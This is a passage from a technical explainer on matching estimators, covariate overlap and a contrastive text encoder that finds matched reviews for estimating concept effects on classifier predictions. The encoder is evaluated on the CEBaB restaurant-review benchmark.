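A sample 100 times as large therefore cuts the noise to a tenth. It cuts the bound on the bias to a hundredth with one covariate, about a third with four, and about four fifths with twenty. Matching converges to the right answer for any $k$, but with three or more covariates the bias can shrink more slowly than the noise, so a confidence interval that ignores the bias can become narrow around a wrong value. Covariates with only a few possible values don't count towards $k$, because exact matches on them eventually appear, but they cause the same problem in small samples.

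Averaged over many samples, the bias can be smaller, because some gaps are positive and others negative. Abadie and Imbens give a formula for the part that doesn't cancel. For one covariate it is proportional to an average over the treated examples of

$$-\left[\frac{f_0'(x)}{f_0(x)}\,\mu_0'(x) + \frac{1}{2}\mu_0''(x)\right]$$

with a positive factor that is larger where controls are scarce. Here $f_0$ is the density of the controls and $\mu_0$ is the average untreated outcome. The first term combines the slope of the control density with the slope of the outcome. For the hospital patients it makes the expression equal to $bx$, so the sickest patients contribute the most bias. The second term comes from curvature in the outcome, which causes bias even if controls are equally common on both sides.

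When the goal is to estimate the effect on the treated, the bias becomes negligible if the number of controls grows faster than the number of treated examples raised to the power $k/2$, where $k$ is the number of covariates. Doubling the treatment group then requires more than four times as many controls with four covariates, and more than a thousand times as many with twenty.

### Why overlap is harder with many covariates

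The hospital example actually violates one of these assumptions. Ordinary overlap holds, because every severity score has some chance of occurring in either group. Strict overlap is the stronger requirement that for some fixed $\eta > 0$

$$\eta \le e(X) \le 1 - \eta$$

where $e(X)$ is the propensity score. At $m = 3$ with equally large groups, a patient with a score of 3.24 has a propensity score of about 0.995, and for sicker patients it comes arbitrarily close to 1. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, point out that a normally distributed covariate can satisfy strict overlap only if its distribution is identical in both groups.

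Their main result concerns what happens as covariates accumulate. Take $p$ uncorrelated covariates, each with variance 1 within each group, and equally large groups. Strict overlap then limits the average difference in means between the groups:

$$\frac{1}{p}\sum_{j=1}^{p}\left|\mu_1^{(j)} - \mu_0^{(j)}\right| \le \frac{1}{\sqrt{p}}\sqrt{\frac{1}{\eta(1-\eta)} - 4}$$

where $\mu_1^{(j)}$ and $\mu_0^{(j)}$ are the means of covariate $j$ in the treatment and control groups. If we require propensity scores between 0.1 and 0.9, the limit is 2.7 standard deviations for one covariate, 0.84 for ten, 0.27 for a hundred and 0.08 for a thousand. Each covariate that differs between the groups adds some evidence about who was treated, and strict overlap caps the total evidence. A hundred independent, normally distributed confounders that each differ by 0.3 standard deviations would look harmless one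 at a time. Together they separate the groups exactly as well as the single severity score does at $m = 3$.

This conflicts with Stuart's advice to include many covariates. The conflict is weaker when the covariates are highly correlated, because they then contain mostly the same information. It disappears if treatment depends on only a few of them, or on one underlying factor such as how ill the patient is, because strict overlap in those few variables guarantees strict overlap in the whole set. But D'Amour and colleagues warn that such a simplification is an assumption about the confounders and may be implausible.

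A learned space with fewer dimensions speeds up the convergence that Abadie and Imbens studied. But if the representation is a balancing score, it can't create overlap, because a balancing score determines the propensity score. An example with a 99.5% chance of treatment given its covariates still has a 99.5% chance given its position in the learned space. To improve overlap, a representation has to discard some information about the treatment, which is safe only if that information has no bearing on the outcome.

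### True and apparent lack of overlap

Some gaps in overlap are permanent. If a hospital gives a drug to everyone over 80, more data from it will never show how those patients fare without the drug. *Addressing Positivity Violations in Causal Effect Estimation using Gaussian Process Priors* (Zhu, Mitra and Roy, 2021) distinguishes this structural violation of positivity from a practical one, where a sample happens to contain, say, no men aged 35 to 45 who took the drug. A larger sample would include some, but without it the analyst has to extrapolate from younger and older men or leave this group out. Rare cell types cause the same problem in laboratory experiments.

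With text, overlap can formally fail even when the confounders overlap well. Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, ask how the politeness of an email affects the time until a reply. Topic and writing level may be confounders, and an analyst who doesn't know how to measure them might adjust for the entire text. But the text also shows whether the email is polite, so given the whole text, the probability of treatment is always 0 or 1 and there is no overlap. The explanations of text classifiers in the earlier sections have the same problem, since a restaurant review normally reveals whether the service was good.

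Their solution is to adjust for two numbers instead of the text:

$$\big(Q(0,X),\; Q(1,X)\big), \qquad Q(t,X) = E[Y \mid T=t, X]$$

The two numbers are the text's predicted outcomes under each value of the treatment. They reflect topic if it affects the reply, but not phrases that reveal politeness and otherwise make no difference to the reply. Gui and Veitch prove that comparing texts with the same two numbers identifies an effect on the treated texts if the text contains all the confounders, readers perceive the treatment as the writer intended it, and the confounding parts of the text don't determine the treatment. This is a controlled direct effect, which excludes anything politeness does by interacting with the other properties of the text.

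A language model has to estimate the two numbers. Gui and Veitch trained DistilBERT to predict the outcomes, estimated a propensity score from the two predictions, and combined the results in a standard formula that corrects for some of the error in each. They tested this with simulated outcomes on 10,685 Amazon reviews of music products. The treatment was a five-star rating rather than one or two stars, and the confounder was whether the product was a CD. A simpler method, which averages the difference between the two predicted outcomes, had average errors between 0.08 and 0.56 across eight settings, when the true effect was 0 or 1. The new method's errors were between 0.002 and 0.11, and smaller in seven of the eight settings. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect only 57% to 87% of the time, compared with at most 2% for the simpler method.

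An analyst could also find matches in this two-dimensional space but, as with the prognostic score, every new outcome would need new pairs.

*Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation*, by Zhang and Cai (2025), describes another way overlap can look worse than it is. The treatment is something outside the text, such as intravenous fluids, and the text is a doctor's note that mentions the confounders among much else. In their simulation, treatment depends on a single hidden confounder, on which the treated and control examples overlap well. The analyst sees only many sparse, noisy proxies for that confounder, and the two groups look much more separate in the proxies. Many estimated propensity scores fall below 0.03 or above 0.97, and the proportion rises with the number of proxies. Zhang and Cai call this an observational-level positivity violation.

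The proxies can't really contain this much information about the treatment. If $C$ is the hidden confounder and the proxies $X$ are related to the treatment only through it, then

$$P(T=1 \mid X) = E[\,P(T=1 \mid C) \mid X\,]$$

as D'Amour and colleagues also show. An average of probabilities can't be more extreme than the most extreme of them, so if those all lie between, say, 0.2 and 0.8, the true propensity score given the proxies does too. The values near 0 and 1 are estimation errors, which become easier to make with more variables and the same number of patients. Adjusting for an entire email is different, because there the extreme probabilities are correct. More data would fix the estimates for the doctor's notes, but it would never make polite and rude emails overlap.

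Zhang and Cai respond by training a model to give weight to only a few words in each note. The training rewards accurate prediction of treatment and outcome, and penalises any dependence between the errors of the two predictions, since such dependence suggests that a confounder is missing. They tested the model on real notes about intensive-care patients with sepsis, with treatments and outcomes simulated from a handful of keywords. Their model produced 11% of propensity scores outside the range from 0.03 to 0.97, compared with 29% and 31% for two established methods that use the whole note. A third method produced only 1.5% outside the range but was less accurate than theirs, so a low share alone doesn't show that a method is accurate.

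The best-performing estimator that uses propensity scores had an average error of 0.26, compared with 0.32 for the strongest competitor. Plain outcome predictions had errors as low as 0.14, but their confidence intervals contained the true value only about a fifth of the time. The keywords also gave an advantage to a method that selects words. When Zhang and Cai spread the confounder over the whole document, selecting words made the estimates worse, and the error of the estimator that relies entirely on propensity scores rose from 0.13 to 0.29.

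Their sensitivity analysis also shows that better overlap can be misleading. Raising the penalty on dependent errors from 100 to 1,000 improved a measure of overlap from 0.40 to 0.57, where 1 matches the true propensity scores, but increased the average error of the estimate from 0.25 to 1.22. The model also became much worse at predicting treatment, which suggests that it had removed confounders along with the noise.

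### Remedies and what they cost

The most common remedy is to drop examples that lack good matches. A caliper drops examples whose nearest match is too far away, and trimming drops those with extreme propensity scores. Both work well on the hospital patients at $m = 3$ if the aim is only to remove bias. For trimming, the table assumes groups of equal size.

| Treated patients kept | Share kept | Average severity | Bias after matching |
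|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 3.0 | $0.31b$ |
| Those with a control within 0.1 | 54% | 2.3 | under $0.01b$ |
| Those with a propensity score from 0.1 to 0.9 | 21% | 1.7 | under $0.001b$ |

The third column shows how dropping patients changes the average effect. If the drug saves each patient a number of days equal to their severity score, the average effect is 3.0 days for all treated patients, 2.3 days for those the caliper keeps, and 1.7 days for those left after trimming. Each figure is correct for its own group, but an analyst who wanted the average for all treated patients gets one of the other two. The three averages would be equal if the effect were the same for everyone.

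The result for the smaller group may still be useful, since it covers the patients whom doctors sometimes treat and sometimes don't. It may not be enough for a policy that will affect everyone. D'Amour and colleagues also prove that the share of examples with propensity scores between $\eta$ and $1-\eta$ can't exceed the error rate of the best possible classifier of treatment, divided by $\eta$. If treatment is predictable with 97% accuracy, at most 30% of the sample can have scores between 0.1 and 0.9.

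Regression bias correction keeps every treated example and adjusts its match. The analyst fits a model $\hat\mu_0$ of the untreated outcome to the controls and adds

$$\hat\mu_0(X_i) - \hat\mu_0(X_{j(i)})$$

to the match's outcome. For the hospital patients, a straight line fitted to the controls has slope $b$, so the correction adds $b$ times the gap and removes all the bias. Simulations by Abadie and Imbens (2011), in *Bias-Corrected Matching Estimators for Average Treatment Effects*, based on data from a job-training programme, also favoured the correction. It had less bias and better confidence intervals than simple matching, and it did well against regression alone.

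But beyond the highest control, the correction is extrapolation. Suppose hospital stays stop getting longer above a severity of 3.24, perhaps because the sickest patients go to another hospital. Simple matching would then be nearly unbiased at $m = 3$, and the correction would introduce a bias of about $-0.3b$. The controls look the same whether or not stays level off, so the analyst can't use them to choose between the two estimates.

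Zhu and colleagues also extrapolate, but they use a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data. In the simplest case there is one treated patient and one control whose covariates differ by $d$. The variance of the estimated effect for the control is

$$v\left[1 - \frac{v}{v+\sigma^2}\,e^{-d^2/\ell^2}\right]$$

where $v$ is the variance of the effect before seeing any data, $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the outcomes, and $\ell$ sets how quickly patients stop being informative about each other. With $v = \sigma^2 = 1$, the variance is 0.5 when the two patients are identical and approaches 1 when they are very different. This keeps the original target population and gives an honest warning where overlap is thin. In those regions, however, the estimate itself returns to the model's starting assumption, which is that the treatment has no effect.

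*Rematching Estimators for Average Treatment Effects* (Hui and Chan, 2026) presents a method that uses the controls ordinary matching ignores. The method first matches each treated example to its nearest control or controls, then matches each unused control to its nearest treated example. It then averages over all the controls matched to each treated example. Hui and Chan prove that this gives lower variance than simple matching and that the bias shrinks at the same rate. With more than one continuous covariate, the method still needs a regression correction for the bias.

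Rematching does little to fix poor overlap, as the hospital example shows. With 200 treated patients at $m = 3$, the least sick treated patient has a score of about 0.25, and some 600 of the 1,000 controls score lower. Rematching attaches nearly all of those controls to this one patient. It doesn't give the sickest treated patients better matches, because any control it attaches to them is less sick than the match they already had.

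Rematching can also remove only a limited amount of variance. Abadie and Imbens found that with one continuous covariate and reasonable overlap, the variance of single-match estimates of the population-average effect is less than 50% above the lowest achievable. With five matches, it is less than 10% above.

*Nearest-neighbour matching on unbounded supports and covariate shift transfer* (Viel, 2026) extends the theory to covariates without upper or lower limits, such as the severity scores, and does not require strict overlap. In the simplest version, the main condition is that the ratio of the treated density to the control density has a finite average over the treated examples. The severity scores meet this condition for every $m$, but the average is $e^{m^2}$, which rises from 2.7 at $m = 1$ to about 8,100 at $m = 3$. A guaranteed rate of convergence is therefore of little use for a study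 with 1,000 controls.

Viel's estimator also needs a maximum distance for matches. If a treated example has no match within that distance, the estimator sets the example's missing outcome to zero, whereas a caliper would drop the example. This is harmless in very large samples, where few examples are affected, but in a small study it could be worse than using a distant match.

In Viel's theory, the rate at which matching converges depends on the intrinsic dimension of the data, which is the more useful result for learned representations. If texts with several hundred coordinates all lie close to a five-dimensional surface, matching converges as fast as it would with five covariates, even if the analyst doesn't know where the surface is.

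### Checks to run before using the matches

A first check for overlap is to train a classifier to predict the treatment from the adjustment set and measure its accuracy on new examples, since a classifier can memorise its training data, as in Zhang and Cai's simulation. D'Amour and colleagues show that strict overlap limits the accuracy of any classifier to $1-\eta$, so 97% accuracy means that some propensity scores are below 0.03 or above 0.97. If the estimated propensity scores are extreme but accuracy on new examples is mediocre, the apparent lack of overlap is probably an estimation error. For text, it also helps to run this check twice, once on the full text and once on the labelled confounders. High accuracy only on the full text suggests that the text reveals the treatment even though the measured confounders overlap.

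The next step is to compute the average gap within pairs for each confounder, keeping its sign. Multiplying this gap by the slope of the outcome on that confounder among the controls gives a rough estimate of the remaining bias, like $0.31b$ above. Plotting the gap against the confounder also helps, because a small average can hide a large gap at one end of the range. These calculations should use the original confounders where possible, such as a review's food label, because examples can be close in a learned space that hasn't preserved the confounders.

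Counting how often the analyst reuses each control shows how much of the estimate rests on a few examples. If control $i$ serves as a match $w_i$ times, the effective number of controls is

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

When 80 of 200 treated patients are matched to the same control, the effective sample size of the matched controls is at most about 6, no matter how many controls the study began with. If a caliper or trimming removes treated examples, the analyst should compare those that remain with the original treated group to see which population the estimated effect now describes.

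Different estimators applied to the same data should roughly agree. When Zhang and Cai used the full notes of real sepsis patients to estimate how intravenous fluids affect readmission to intensive care, three standard estimators gave changes in probability of +0.04, +0.90 and −0.20. This spread shows that the full notes didn't support a reliable estimate. After Zhang and Cai added laboratory values and other records and applied their word selection, the estimates were −0.05, +0.02 and −0.03. These could still be wrong, since the true effect is unknown and the estimators may all lack the same unmeasured confounder.

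## Training a text encoder to find matches

Gat and colleagues build their causal representation space with an encoder, a model that computes a text's representation. They train the encoder on good and bad matches for each training text. It learns to place reviews close together if they differ only in service, and far apart if they differ in food, even when the reviews share most of their words.

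### What the method needs

The method takes a causal graph, a training set labelled with the concepts in the adjustment set, and a candidate set labelled with the treatment concept. Gat and colleagues randomly split 1,463 restaurant reviews from *CEBaB* in half to form the training and candidate sets. Human annotators had labelled each review positive, negative or neutral for food, service, ambiance and noise. The adjustment set for each concept is the other three, so each concept needs its own encoder.

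The graph only has to supply the adjustment set, so two different graphs that give the same adjustment set lead to the same encoder. The graph doesn't have to specify how strongly the manager affects the food or how diners turn a bad evening into sentences. The effect must also be identifiable, meaning that the graph and the observable data are enough to determine it. In some graphs with unrecorded confounders, the effect isn't identifiable, and no choice of matches will help.

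Gat and colleagues rely on an expert to draw the graph and expect this work to become more automatic. *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (2026) presents a method for learning a graph from texts. It finds concepts that separate a language model's predicted classes, records the value the model assigns to each concept in each text, and generates chains of counterfactual texts to supplement sparse data before inferring the arrows. But this graph describes how the model organises concepts when making a prediction. To choose matches, an analyst needs to know why good food and good service occur together in real reviews, and a graph of the model's inference may not show that.

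### Four sets of texts for each review

Suppose we want to change the service from bad to good in the review "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter." The method builds four sets of texts around this review. The examples here are invented.

| Set | Example | How it relates to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactuals, $X_{CF}$ | "Excellent lobster and decor, and a friendly waiter." | An edit that changes only the service |
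| Valid matches, $X_M$ | "Delicious pasta, a lovely room, and the kindest staff." | Another diner's review with the same food, ambiance and noise labels |
| Misspecified counterfactuals, $X_{\neg CF}$ | "Awful lobster, excellent decor, and a rude waiter." | An edit that changes the wrong concept |
| Invalid matches, $X_{\neg M}$ | "Great staff, but cold soup and an ugly dining room." | Another diner's review that differs on at least one adjustment concept |

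ChatGPT writes the texts in the first and third sets, including up to ten counterfactuals per review. The second and fourth sets contain real reviews from the training half. The paper defines valid matches by the adjustment concepts alone, but a review must also describe good service to be usable as a match for this change.

Placing the original text near its counterfactuals trains the encoder to ignore whatever the edit changed. If the edit changed only the service, the representation drops the information that reveals the treatment, which reduces the apparent lack of overlap that Gui and Veitch found in whole texts. But if ChatGPT adds linen tablecloths along with a friendly waiter, the encoder also learns to ignore tablecloths and may lose evidence about price that it should have kept.

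The misspecified counterfactual still has a rude waiter, so it is never a candidate when we search for reviews with good service. It serves as a decoy during training because it shares nearly all its words with the original but differs on a confounder. An encoder that relies on shared wording will place it too close to the original.

### Sorting reviews and filtering edits

To build the sets, Gat and colleagues first train a predictor for each of the four concepts. Each predictor is a copy of RoBERTa, a small language model, fine-tuned on the labelled reviews to output positive, negative or neutral. They then use the predictions to sort the training reviews into valid and invalid matches. Labels from ChatGPT can replace the human ones with little effect on the results.

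Three adjustment concepts with three values each give 27 combinations. If a third of the roughly 730 training reviews had good service and the combinations were equally common, each combination would contain about nine potential matches. Real reviews are less evenly spread, so some combinations will have very few matches or none.

The predictors also screen ChatGPT's edits. They exclude an edit from the counterfactual set if it should have changed only the service but also appears to change the food, ambiance or noise. Simple rules remove empty outputs and refusals. If each predictor is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the filter wrongly rejects 27% of good edits, because any of the three predictors can wrongly detect a change. But it lets through at most about 8% of the edits that changed one adjustment concept. Rejecting that many good edits is reasonable when ChatGPT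 can write several versions of each review.

The filter can't catch changes outside the labelled concepts. *LLMs for Generating and Evaluating Counterfactuals* compared several language models on three tasks and found that their counterfactuals were fluent but often changed more than necessary. A longer or more formal rewrite of the rude-waiter review would pass the filter as long as the lobster and decor stayed excellent. The encoder would then learn to ignore differences in length or formality, although both can affect an individual prediction. Someone rebuilding the method could limit how many words an edit may change.

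### The contrastive loss and its temperature

Training minimises a contrastive loss, which is low when a text is more similar to the examples in a positive set $X_+$ than to those in a negative set $X_-$:

$$\mathcal{L}(x, X_+, X_-) = -\log \frac{\sum_{x_+} e^{s(x,x_+)/\tau}}{\sum_{x_+} e^{s(x,x_+)/\tau} + \sum_{x_-} e^{s(x,x_-)/\tau}}$$

Here $s$ is the cosine similarity between the representations of two texts, and $\tau$ is a positive number called the temperature. In each training step, the method draws one text at random from each set, so both sums have a single term. Writing $s_+$ and $s_-$ for the two similarities, the loss simplifies to

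$$\log\left(1 + e^{-(s_+ - s_-)/\tau}\right)$$

and depends only on the gap $s_+ - s_-$. The table shows the loss for three gaps, with the relative strength of the push to widen each gap in brackets. A full-strength push is 1.

| Gap $s_+ - s_-$ | $\tau = 0.1$ | $\tau = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 (wrong order) | 3.05 (0.95) | 0.85 (0.57) |
| 0 | 0.69 (0.50) | 0.69 (0.50) |
| 0.3 (right order) | 0.05 (0.05) | 0.55 (0.43) |

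At the lower temperature, which Gat and colleagues use, training adjusts a pair in the wrong order about twenty times as strongly as a pair in the right order by the same margin. At a temperature of 1, it adjusts the two almost equally, so much of the training goes to pairs that need no correction.

Wang and Liu (2020), in *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss*, studied the temperature for images, where each image has one positive example (an altered copy of itself) and many negatives (all the other images). They showed that the share of the push that falls on negative $j$ is

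$$\frac{e^{s_j/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{s_k/\tau}}$$

so a low temperature concentrates training on the negatives most similar to the image. As $\tau$ approaches zero, only the single closest negative matters, and only if it is closer than the positive. Models trained on that limiting loss learned nothing useful. As $\tau$ grows without bound, every negative gets the same push, and models trained that way did clearly worse than those trained with ordinary temperatures.

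When each comparison has only one negative, all the repulsion falls on it, so the temperature affects the balance between comparisons rather than between negatives. Wang and Liu also found that very low temperatures drive apart images of the same kind of object, because the loss treats every other image as a negative. The labels reduce this problem for reviews, since most of the negatives differ on a confounder. The exception is the comparison that pushes valid matches below counterfactuals, where the valid matches are the negatives.

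### Six comparisons that produce one ranking

The full loss has six terms, one for each pair of sets:

$$\begin{aligned}\mathcal{L}(x_t) = {} & \mathcal{L}(x_t, X_{CF}, X_M) + \mathcal{L}(x_t, X_{CF}, X_{\neg CF}) + \mathcal{L}(x_t, X_{CF}, X_{\neg M}) \\ & + \mathcal{L}(x_t, X_M, X_{\neg CF}) + \mathcal{L}(x_t, X_M, X_{\neg M}) + \mathcal{L}(x_t, X_{\neg CF}, X_{\neg M})\end{aligned}$$

Counterfactuals are the positive set in all three loss terms that include them. Valid matches are positive in two terms and negative in one, misspecified counterfactuals are positive in one and negative in two, and invalid matches are always negative. The loss is therefore lowest when counterfactuals are most similar to the original, followed by valid matches, then misspecified counterfactuals, then invalid matches.

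Suppose that before training, the encoder gives the rude-waiter review a similarity of 0.85 to its counterfactual, 0.50 to the valid match, 0.90 to the misspecified counterfactual and 0.55 to the invalid match. The two edits score high because they reuse the original's words. With $\tau = 0.1$, the six terms are as follows.

| Should be closer | Should be farther | Gap | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | Valid match | 0.35 | 0.03 |
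| Counterfactual | Misspecified counterfactual | −0.05 | 0.97 |
| Counterfactual | Invalid match | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Valid match | Misspecified counterfactual | −0.40 | 4.02 |
| Valid match | Invalid match | −0.05 | 0.97 |
| Misspecified counterfactual | Invalid match | 0.35 | 0.03 |

Two thirds of the total loss of 6.07 comes from the fourth row. To reduce it, the encoder has to place another diner's review of good pasta closer to the original than a near-copy with awful lobster, which means giving more weight to food quality than to shared words. If training moved the four similarities to 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0, the total loss would fall to 0.15.

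The three comparisons between neighbours would be enough to define the ranking, since they imply the other three. Including the other three still affects training. If all four similarities start out equal, the neighbouring comparisons alone raise the counterfactual's similarity and lower the invalid match's, while their effects on the valid match and the misspecified counterfactual cancel. With all six comparisons, the valid match's similarity also rises and the misspecified counterfactual's falls.

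A valid match ranks above any example with different food because it removes confounding. The counterfactual ranks higher still because it also keeps the original's style and length, which matter for an individual effect. A misspecified counterfactual ranks above an invalid match because it keeps the original writer's phrasing. One sentence in the paper reverses the order of these last two, stating that the method prefers invalid matches to misspecified counterfactuals because they may share syntax or style with the true counterfactual. That sentence appears to have swapped the two names, since the loss, the formal ranking that follows it, and the reasoning about style all support the opposite order.

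The ranking treats all invalid matches alike. A review that differs only in noise ranks no better than one that differs in food, ambiance and noise, so the loss doesn't directly train the encoder to recognize which mismatch is least harmful. This matters most when no candidate is a valid match, which often happens under strong confounding. The encoder may still rank near misses sensibly, but only as a by-product of training.

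### Training settings

The encoder starts from a version of MPNet already trained to give similar representations to sentences with similar meanings. Gat and colleagues also tried RoBERTa but chose MPNet because its loss on held-out reviews was lower. They use a learning rate of 0.000005. The main text gives 15 passes through the training data and the appendix gives 12, but the difference probably matters little because they keep the saved version with the lowest loss on held-out reviews.

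Selecting the version that best estimated effects on a particular classifier's predictions might have given a better encoder. But it would have required access to that classifier, and the matches would then have depended on the model under study.

### Finding a match for a new review

For a new text, the encoder outputs one list of numbers for each token, which is a word or part of a word. The average of these lists is the text's representation. An analyst does the same for every candidate with the target treatment value, a set written $D(T=t')$, and takes the one with the highest cosine similarity:

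$$m_1(x_t) = \underset{x' \in D(T=t')}{\arg\max}\; s(x_t, x')$$

This small example uses three numbers per text instead of several hundred. The rude-waiter review has the representation (4, 3, 0), and a classifier predicts 3.1 stars for it. All three candidates describe good service, and none mentions noise.

| Candidate | Representation | Cosine similarity | Predicted stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Superb steak in a beautiful room, and our server was a delight." | (3, 4, 0) | 0.96 | 4.5 |
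| "Wonderful pasta and a kind server, but a dingy room." | (4, −3, 0) | 0.28 | 3.6 |
| "Rubbery lobster and shabby decor, but friendly waiter." | (0, −3, 4) | −0.36 | 2.2 |

The first similarity is (4×3 + 3×4 + 0×0) / (5×5) = 0.96, where each 5 is the length of one list. The steak review is the closest match, so the estimated effect of good service is 4.5 − 3.1 = 1.4 stars. If the true counterfactual would have scored 4.6, the true effect is 1.5 stars and the estimate is close.

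An encoder that relied on shared words might choose the review about the rubbery lobster, and the analyst would conclude that a friendly waiter lowers the restaurant's rating by 0.9 stars. With so few candidates, Top-K matching would also lower the estimate, to 0.95 for K = 2 and 0.33 for K = 3. The paper's classifiers output a probability for each of five star ratings, so the real estimate is a list of five differences in probability.

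The candidate set needs labels only for the treatment. The encoder compares food, ambiance and noise, so those concepts don't need labels in the candidates or the new review. Labelling them in a sample of the matches would still be a sensible check.

### Asking a language model for the counterfactual instead

The main alternative to matching is to have a language model write the friendly-waiter version of each new review. The prompt specifies the treatment concept, its new value, and the adjustment concepts to hold fixed. Gat and colleagues tried this with instructions alone and with three worked examples per concept, or only twelve human-written counterfactuals for all four concepts. They also fine-tuned T5, a much smaller model, on pairs of reviews and human-written edits. As an equivalent to Top-K matching, the model writes K versions and the analyst averages the effects.

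Generation doesn't depend on the candidate set, so it can produce a review of a cheap restaurant with a friendly waiter even if no real review describes one. On human-edited reviews, generated counterfactuals also gave more accurate effect estimates than matches did. Gat and colleagues proposed matching mainly for its speed, low cost and privacy.

They timed the methods on texts of 50 tokens. The row for exact matching shows a simpler method, which predicts the adjustment concepts of the new text and picks a random candidate that has the same values for all of them.

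| Method | One text | 100 texts | 100 texts, K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT with examples | 2.52 s | 252 s | 298 s |
| Fine-tuned T5 | 0.84 s | 84 s | 102 s |
| Exact matching on predicted concepts | 0.86 s | 1.95 s | 1.95 s |
| Trained encoder | 0.03 s | 0.27 s | 0.27 s |

The claim that matching is up to 1,000 times faster comes from the batches of 100 texts. For these, the encoder is about 930 times as fast as ChatGPT with one counterfactual per text and 1,100 times as fast with ten. For a single text, it is about 84 times as fast. Increasing K adds almost no time for the encoder, since it has already ranked all the candidates, and going from 250 to 1,000 candidates made no measurable difference either.

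ChatGPT takes a hundred times as long for 100 texts as for one, so the requests probably ran one after another. Sending them in parallel would be much faster but would cost the same. The timings also date from 2023, and a different model or provider would change the ratio. The encoder should still be much faster, because it processes the whole text at once, while a language model generates its output one token at a time.

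Matching also requires many generated texts to train the encoder before it can explain anything. Ten counterfactuals for each of 730 training reviews come to 7,300 texts, not counting the misspecified ones. An analyst who wants to explain 200 predictions would need fewer texts by asking the language model for counterfactuals directly, since even ten for each prediction come to only 2,000. Matching is the better choice for explaining tens of thousands of texts, or when a website has to show an explanation immediately.

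The privacy advantage is similarly limited, because although no new text leaves the organisation once the encoder is trained, the training reviews went to ChatGPT. A hospital that can't share any patient's messages would have to generate the edits with a model on its own computers, or train on real texts alone, which Gat and colleagues found workable but less precise. A fine-tuned T5 also runs locally, and at 0.84 seconds per text it may be fast enough, provided the hospital can pay people to write the training pairs.

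### Direct and total effects

In the graph for restaurant reviews, none of the four concepts influences another, so there are no mediators. In the medical example, sore throat mediates the cough's effect and loss of taste is a confounder. The choice between direct and total effects there changes both the four sets and the prompt.

For the direct effect, the adjustment set contains loss of taste and sore throat. A valid match is then a patient with a mild cough who agrees with the original patient on both symptoms. A text that changes the sore throat counts as misspecified, and the language model is prompted to keep both symptoms fixed. For the total effect, the adjustment set contains only loss of taste. Valid matches may or may not have a sore throat, and the prompt includes a note that a weaker cough could affect the throat.

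*LIBERTy* compares four prompts that differ in their instructions about the other concepts. The first specifies only the change. The second also fixes all other concepts, which corresponds to a direct effect. The third forbids changes to the confounders and doesn't mention mediators. The fourth fixes the confounders and names the mediators without fixing them, which is the natural choice for a total effect.

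A total effect is harder to estimate because the mediator has to change as often as it would in reality. Suppose a severe cough adds 0.20 to the predicted probability of a disease, and a sore throat, the mediator, adds 0.10. Suppose also that 70% of patients with a severe cough have a sore throat, compared with 30% of those with a mild one. The direct effect of weakening the cough is −0.20. The average total effect is −0.24, because sore throats also become 40 percentage points less common. The estimate is −0.20 if a language model never changes the sore throat when it weakens the cough, and −0.27 if it always removes it.

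Gat and colleagues show two counterfactuals that GPT-4 wrote with the total-effect prompt. One leaves the sore throat nearly unchanged, and the other makes it milder. They acknowledge that a language model may misrepresent how often each outcome occurs, and suggest giving the generated texts different weights to correct this.

A trained encoder has the same problem. Choosing at random among the valid matches would give roughly the right share of sore throats, because the candidates are real patients with mild coughs. But the encoder chooses the nearest match. If most of the edits in its training data left sore throats unchanged, it will tend to match patients with sore throats to other patients with sore throats, moving the estimate from the total effect towards the direct effect. So as well as removing a mediator from the adjustment set, the analyst must train the encoder on counterfactuals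 that let the mediator vary, and should check how common it is among the matches.

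## Tests against edited counterfactual texts

Gat and colleagues tested their encoder on *CEBaB*, a set of restaurant reviews in which people have written an approximate counterfactual for each test review. The classifier under study scores the original and the edited version, and the difference between the two scores is the reference effect. A matching method must estimate that effect from other reviews, without access to the edited version.

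### How people edited the reviews

Abraham and colleagues began with 2,299 OpenTable reviews of 1,084 restaurants. Crowdworkers rewrote them to meet goals such as making the service good or removing any sign of how noisy the restaurant was, which brought the collection to 15,089 texts. Five workers then labelled every text on food, service, ambiance and noise, and five gave it an overall rating from one to five stars. A concept counts as "unknown" if the text doesn't reveal it. (Gat and colleagues call this value neutral.)

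Each concept has three values and six possible changes, such as negative to positive or positive to unknown. The four concepts give 24 changes, which Gat and colleagues call interventions. They weight all 24 equally when averaging errors, although some changes have far more edited pairs than others. *CEBaB* has 1,316 pairs of texts that differ only in whether the food is bad or unmentioned, but 208 such pairs for noise.

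The majority label matched the workers' goal for 99% of the edits. Changing a concept from negative to positive raised the human rating by an average of 1.84 stars for food, 0.98 for service, 0.93 for ambiance and 0.72 for noise. Abraham and colleagues also trained BERT, a small language model, to predict the ratings, and its predictions rose by 1.90, 1.42, 1.27 and 0.75 stars, respectively. BERT's predictions overstated the effects of service and ambiance, possibly because good service and ambiance tend to accompany good food in its training reviews. A faithful explanation of BERT should still report 1.42 for service, since that is the effect on BERT's predictions.

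### How close an edit comes to the counterfactual

Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) point out in *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* that nobody observes the true counterfactual review. An edited review only approximates it, as does another diner's review that matches the original on every concept except the changed one. Wu and colleagues trained models to imitate a classifier's response to a changed concept, using either 19,684 pairs with human edits or 74,574 pairs of separate reviews. Both versions beat the earlier methods on *CEBaB*, but each classifier needs its own imitator, and Gat and colleagues compared only methods that work for any classifier.

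Some edits change more than the intended concept. In one pair, the version with negative ambiance reads "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" and the version that should leave the ambiance unknown reads "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!" Their majority ratings are one star and five stars, and the benchmark treats this four-star difference as the effect of no longer mentioning the ambiance.

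Two people can also edit the same review differently. *CEBaB* includes 176 pairs of edits made to the same original with the same goal. In most pairs, the two majority ratings differ by at most one star, and Abraham and colleagues conclude that this noise has no major impact. But for an individual review, a difference of one star is as large as the average effect of service. Running a classifier on both edits in each pair would show how much error comes from the references themselves, but Gat and colleagues don't report this.

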